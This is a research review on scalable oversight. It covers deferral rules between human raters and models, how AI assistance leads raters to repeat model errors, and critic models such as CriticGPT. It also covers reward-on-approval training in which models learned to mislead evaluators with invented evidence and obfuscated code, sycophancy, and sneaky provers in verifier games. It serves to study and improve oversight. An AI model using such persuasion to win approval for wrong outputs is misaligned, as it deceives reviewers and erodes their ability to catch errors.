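Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied oversight beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour, and compared GPT-5-mini with 420 crowdworkers. After dropping one source on which the model was nearly perfect, they set their deferral rules on 40% of the remaining items and tested the rules on the other 952.

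The model was right on 68.9% of the test items and the crowdworkers' majority answer on 49.9%. The crowdworkers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect deferral rule would have scored 77.8%. The best deferral rules reached 69.3%, a net gain of 0.4 points, or about four items, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The rules failed mainly because the model was often confident when it was wrong. People had the right answer on 85 items that the model got wrong, and the rule sent only 9 of those to people. The model's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%.

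People were also no better than the model on the items it was least sure about. On 122 such items, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority 35.2%. These items were hard for both the model and people, whereas Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences were hard mainly for the AI rater.

#### Help from the model's two best answers

Xu and colleagues tried two forms of assistance on these items. In one, the model showed its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's. About two thirds of this improvement came from items the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On the items the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

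The researchers describe this as over-reliance, because 61% of participants adopted a suggestion even when the model was wrong. But on average, participants were no less accurate on those items than unaided people. The advice mainly passed on the model's answer, which is of little use in a system that can read that answer directly.

The other method split each question into an average of nine subtasks. People answered the ones the model was unsure about, and the model combined all the answers. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, though there were very few of them. It failed on all 17 items about deception because the subtasks left out the actual question. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

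### How assistance made raters repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues extended this work to 3,957 items from safety-relevant tasks, such as judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and combined three answers per item by vote.

Without assistance, these small panels were right on 62.5% of the items, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Only the panels were right on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk), so an oracle that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers selected tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so these figures don't show how much people could add on ordinary outputs.

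The study tested two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split questions into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without assistance, then with it.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
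|---|---|---|
| Panel accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |

(The accuracy where the model was right and the assisted opportunity follow from the paper's other figures.)

Panel accuracy changed by only a point or two, but the panels corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidates, even an oracle would have scored only 72.4%. In the Gemini group, assistance made the raters' judgements less useful as a check on the model, although average accuracy alone would suggest that it had improved oversight.

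In one example, raters judged whether an assistant's last message was deceptive. The assistant had given a user a statistic that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers judged it honest, although these included the correct answer.

On this deception test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate answer was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top answer, so the written reasons may have persuaded them. Offering alternatives did not encourage raters to think independently when one of them came with a much better argument.

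In the subtask method, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about different cultures and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters therefore mostly checked a chain of answers that already led to Gemini's conclusion.

Assistance also made raters miss more unsafe plans. On detailed plans for a household robot, they correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe ones without assistance, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Assistance made them more accurate on safe plans.

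#### Limits of the comparison

These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks unaided, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the difference. Sonnet always supplied candidates and Gemini always supplied subtasks, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model caused a given effect.

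On two factual tasks, the assistants also lacked web search, which the models used for comparison had. This may help explain why Sonnet's candidates lowered panel accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those tasks. It can't explain why correct judgements of unsafe robot plans fell, because those judgements require no search.

The comparison also depends on panel size. At first, some unaided panels had about seven ratings per item, while assisted ones had about three. A vote of seven is usually more accurate than a vote of three, so assistance looked worse than it was. Shi and colleagues found this error and removed the extra ratings.

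### Deferral rules that rarely found the right cases

Shi and colleagues tested simple deferral rules based on the model's confidence, either alone or together with the raters' confidence, in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, calibration method and source of answers. For each combination, they chose the rule that did best on the test items, which favours the rules. On average, the chosen rule still scored 0.3 points lower than the raters or the model alone, whichever was better on that task.

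Some rules did better when the researchers pooled all 3,163 test items. The best rules reached about 68%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for unaided raters. The gain was statistically significant, but an oracle would have gained 12 points. The average is lower because it includes poor confidence measures and compares each rule with whichever party was better on each task.

The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Calibrating the scores did not necessarily improve this.

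On one group of robot tasks, raters correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. But Sonnet often repeated the same wrong answer, so a rule that measured confidence by consistency left the decision with Sonnet and missed 39 corrections on unsafe tasks.

#### Training a model to recognise its own errors

The researchers also trained several confidence estimators for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internal workings they could access. The most elaborate, Confidence LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. It takes a question and the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. A simpler linear probe makes the prediction directly from the model's internal activity.

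These methods train a model to recognise its own errors without accounting for the raters' errors. The oracle-trained router comes closest to learning to defer. It learned from 794 questions with recorded human and model answers to predict, from the question alone, whether a person would do better than Qwen. But only the deferral rule was trained, so the training was staged rather than joint.

| Task | Qwen alone | Unaided raters | Confidence LoRA | Oracle-trained router | Oracle |
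|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred reply | 41.0% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning | 40.3% | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Factual search | 7.9% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Detecting deceptive messages | 36.9% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| When group differences matter | 48.3% | 37.9% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
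| Household robot safety | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Detecting sabotage | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

Neither method consistently beat the better of Qwen and the human raters. The oracle-trained router sent 95.8% of questions to the raters, so it mostly learned that they were better overall. It produced 13 more correct answers than always using the raters. Most of that advantage came from the reasoning task, where the router sent logic puzzles to Qwen more often than other questions.

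Confidence LoRA looked more promising in a separate test on Xu and colleagues' items. On the test's safety-related tasks, it separated Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones better than consistency across five answers did (0.73 compared with 0.62, where 0.5 is chance), and it needed only one answer. It did better where Qwen repeated the same mistake every time, which consistency cannot detect.

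A similar estimator trained to predict whether a *person* would be right scored only 0.61. This is a serious obstacle for learning to defer, which depends on predicting the reviewer's errors. But the estimators had only a few hundred training items, and the answers came from many different people. A single reviewer who consistently makes the same kinds of mistakes might be easier to predict.

People can also try to write down what humans and AI are each better at. In Xu and colleagues' data, people tended to recognise social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for a language model that decided whether a person or the AI should answer each question. On average, this did about one point worse than always using the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patterns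 from the earlier tasks did not carry over to the new ones.

### Different errors and lucky guesses

Despite these failures, people's errors were less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60). An oracle choosing between people and one of the models would have scored 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for one choosing between the two models. Unaided panels also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight tasks, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

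If developers replace human raters with a second AI rater, agreement between the two models provides less reassurance than agreement between two independent checks would. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that in safety research, an overall assessment can be wrong even if each result is right, because researchers misjudge how correlated the uncertainties are.

But a low correlation can also come from guessing. If someone answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, their errors are uncorrelated with the model's, and they are right on half of the questions the model gets wrong. An oracle would count all of these correct answers as opportunities to defer to the person, but no real deferral rule could predict which they are.

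The sabotage transcripts in Xu and colleagues' study had the largest opportunity of any task, at 21.9%, but there is little reason to think the raters had knowledge the model lacked. The model was wrong on 27 of the 64 transcripts, and the raters' majority was right on 14 of those, about as many as random guessing would get. Overall, the raters were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

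The labels for these transcripts are also questionable. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed its hidden task, and non-deceptive if it completed only its official one. A rater who flagged a failed attempt at sabotage would therefore be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used the same source, found a transcript that contained the suspicious behaviour the model had described but was labelled non-deceptive.

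On the four of eight tasks in Shi and colleagues' study that had only two possible answers, unaided raters corrected about as many of Sonnet's errors as random guessing would have, or fewer. The oracle's score therefore overstates what a deferral rule could achieve. This doesn't prove that the raters were guessing, since their refusals of unsafe robot instructions followed a clear pattern.

Lucky guesses are much less likely on the factual search task, where raters had to write the answer, and on the cultural task, where they had to judge four statements correctly. People still corrected Sonnet on about a tenth of the items in each task. These are also the tasks where deferral rules significantly improved on Sonnet, by up to 5.0 points for factual search and 1.5 points for cultural knowledge.

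### Why fact-checking was easier to divide

Jain and colleagues found complementarity using a simple confidence threshold, while Shi and colleagues mostly did not, even with more elaborate methods. The studies differed in tasks, models, raters and assistance, so any explanation for their different results is partly conjecture.

The best-supported difference is that Jain and colleagues could identify cases where people were clearly better than the AI rater. When the AI rater was unsure about a fact, people could still search for it and judge the sources. Knowing that a model is unsure about a logic puzzle or a deceptive conversation helps less if people have no better way to find the answer. The gain on Shi and colleagues' factual search task fits this explanation, but Gemini was already right on 89.2% of those questions, and deferring to people added at most 0.4 points.

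Confidence may also be easier to use when there is only one task. Jain and colleagues set one threshold for one kind of question, using dozens of runs per sentence, while Shi and colleagues fitted their rules across several tasks, using five answers per item. A confidence of 80% could mean that people are likely to do better than the AI on one task and worse on another, so a separate rule for each task might work better if there were enough data to fit it. But Xu and colleagues fitted separate thresholds for most of their tasks and still gained little.

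The results differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold on the test sentences, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on separate training items, which is a stricter test. The gain in fact-checking was also only 1.6 points before assistance, so the contrast between the studies is smaller than "success" and "failure" suggest.

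The difference in the type of assistance may matter more. The most useful version in Jain et al. showed raters evidence without a verdict. Xu et al. and Shi et al. showed them candidate answers or partly completed reasoning, which resembles the versions that caused over-reliance in fact-checking. Neither study tested showing evidence alone. Shi et al. recommend trying this, as well as asking raters for their own answer before they see any advice, and testing both methods on the model's confident errors.

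A direct test would use the same items and the same model for all raters, and randomly assign them to work unaided, with evidence alone, or with a verdict. It would need to be repeated as raters gained practice and as newer models replaced the ones in these studies.

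## Critics trained to find what reviewers miss, and training that rewards approval

The assistants that led Shi and colleagues' raters to correct fewer errors were general-purpose models, not trained to expose mistakes. To train an assistant for that purpose, a developer has to define success. The developer could reward correct final decisions, judged against a label the reviewer did not supply, or reward the reviewer's approval. Both fit the model to the reviewer, but only the second can reward it when the reviewer accepts a wrong answer.

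| Answer under review | Reviewer's decision | Reward for a correct decision | Reward for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | approves | 1 | 1 |
| Right | rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | rejects | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | approves | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a reviewer never notices a certain kind of bug and so approves every program that contains it. A comment that exposes the bug makes the reviewer reject the program. That raises the reward for a correct decision from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward for approval from 1 to 0. If the reviewer would have caught the bug anyway, the comment changes neither reward.

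A model that fixes the bug earns the full reward under both objectives, so rewarding approval does not always encourage hiding errors. It becomes dangerous when persuading reviewers is easier than fixing the bug. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and reviewers approve all its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60 + 16 = 76%. Correcting five more answers in every hundred would raise this to 79%. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 65% of them, would raise it to 86%.

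Rewarding correct decisions suits an assistant better than the model that writes the answers, which could earn full marks with obvious mistakes that everyone rejects. (The accept-or-solve utility also rewards correct final decisions.)

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write comments on ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model.

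The reward therefore still came from a person's approval. But the contractors knew where the bug was because they had inserted it themselves, so they were unlikely to approve a critique that ignored it. Contractors also agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. To control this trade-off, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

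reward model's score + bonus × number of comments.

For example, one critique might score 2.0 with two comments and another 1.4 with five. A bonus of 0.1 per comment puts the shorter critique ahead, 2.2 to 1.9, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with natural errors that people had already found, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone 60% of the time. These joint critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented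 bugs and trivial complaints, though more than critiques by people alone.

Besides measuring the quality of critiques, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques led to correct decisions. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which failed its tests, and 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help the contractors. The researchers had needed many attempts by ChatGPT to find problems this hard, and the critic could seldom spot the remaining bugs in a single critique.

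Contractors were asked to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug at least once in three tries, so CriticGPT's training concentrated on the critic's weak points rather than the blind spots of any particular person. The bugs were also harder for people to find than natural ones, but no one selected them for that reason.

### Critics since 2025

OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the team accepted that it would miss some bugs. They want comments that maximise

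P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. This calculation accounts for the chance that the developer would find the bug unaided only through the average time saved. If developers find half of such bugs anyway, that average falls to 30 minutes and the threshold rises to 38%. A critic fitted to a particular developer should therefore comment more readily on the kinds of bug that developer tends to miss.

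Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This measures approval, since a developer can accept a mistaken comment or dismiss a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known bugs the reviewer could find, but the test contained only bugs that people had already identified, so it cannot show how well the reviewer finds bugs that people miss. They report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures.

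Other recent critics help a model, rather than a person, correct its work. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a critic that helps another model revise its answers. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares two kinds of critics, some trained on whether their critiques lead to better revisions and others on another model's preferences between critiques. The preference-trained critics wrote more thorough analyses, but their suggestions were often vague and occasionally wrong.

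Rewarding accuracy can also make a critic less lenient. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that critiques its own reasoning. At first, the model recognised 98.8% of right answers but only 11.4% of wrong ones. A reward for accurate critiques raised its detection of wrong reasoning steps from 31.6% to 57.3%, measured against labels from GPT-5-mini.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) comes closer to fitting a critic to one partner. A small critic learns from a stronger critic's comments on a fixed coding agent's work, so its training data contain that agent's typical mistakes. A developer could do something similar for a human reviewer by inserting bugs into code, keeping the bugs the reviewer misses, and rewarding a critic when its comments lead the reviewer to the correct decision. The training would also need bug-free code, or the critic could learn to make the reviewer reject everything.

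### When approval rises faster than correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The first model's reward came from models of human judgement. The second was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

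New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

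Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

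Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. The models were then correct more often, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased far less than it did after training on approval. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models learned to choose better answers but not to explain them, which left many evaluators unsure.

#### A failed replication

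Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded plausible.

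Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This undermines the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produced the effect. The replication did not repeat the human study, so it does not show that the corrected model would mislead people less. It also did not rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task, where training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had deliberately limited the information to imitate realistic human evaluation, but the team's paper had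 not mentioned this.

The two sets of results are compatible with the payoff table. A reward model that never sees the passage can't check any answer against it, so the model being trained can increase its reward only by sounding right. If the reward model can check answers against the passage, being right is a good way to earn approval. Training on approval is therefore most dangerous where reviewers lack the time, information or skill to recognise an error.

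Real products have shown sycophancy, a related problem in which a model tells people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which such a bias leads the learned reward to favour agreement over correctness. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that systems trained on user feedback have already done so.

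### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

Training on correctness alone can leave answers hard to judge, so a developer may want to reward clarity as well. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether they are right.

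The prover is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that do. The verifier then trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including those that fooled it, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it. Unlike training on approval, this method penalises the helpful prover for a convincing wrong answer.

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness as on those from a less heavily trained model. Training with a verifier kept solutions as easy to judge as they had been at the start, but the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained only for correctness. The researchers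 call this loss a legibility tax.

The method worked best when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, but this did not significantly improve people's judgements in a pilot study with some design flaws.

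Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The older method may have scored so low partly because its model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

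The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the solver was wrong 43% of the time here. The method is therefore safe only if the checker can reject a well-written argument for a wrong answer. Training either version also requires problems with known answers, and a small model may not miss the same errors as a human reviewer.

### Labels, new reviewers and audits

Independent labels are the most direct safeguard. They can come from inserted errors, full test suites or later outcomes, such as biopsy results. Developers should also check that whoever or whatever supplies the reward has enough information to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This check would have exposed the missing passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

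Reviewers whose judgements were not used in training can reveal whether a model has learned to please particular people. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were new to the models and still approved more wrong outputs after training, so new reviewers may miss the same errors as the original ones. The new reviewers should judge cases with known answers, and some should have more time or different expertise.

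An organisation also needs to audit cases that its reviewers passed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The gap overstates the benefit of showing people a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some critiques may also have persuaded people to lower ratings over problems that were not serious.

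Experts with enough time would avoid the selection problem by judging a random sample of approved answers. In the example at the start of this section, persuasion raised the share of approved answers that were wrong from 21% to 30%, so experts auditing 400 approved answers would find about 121 errors instead of 84. Approval also rose, from 76% to 86%, which would look like progress without the audit.
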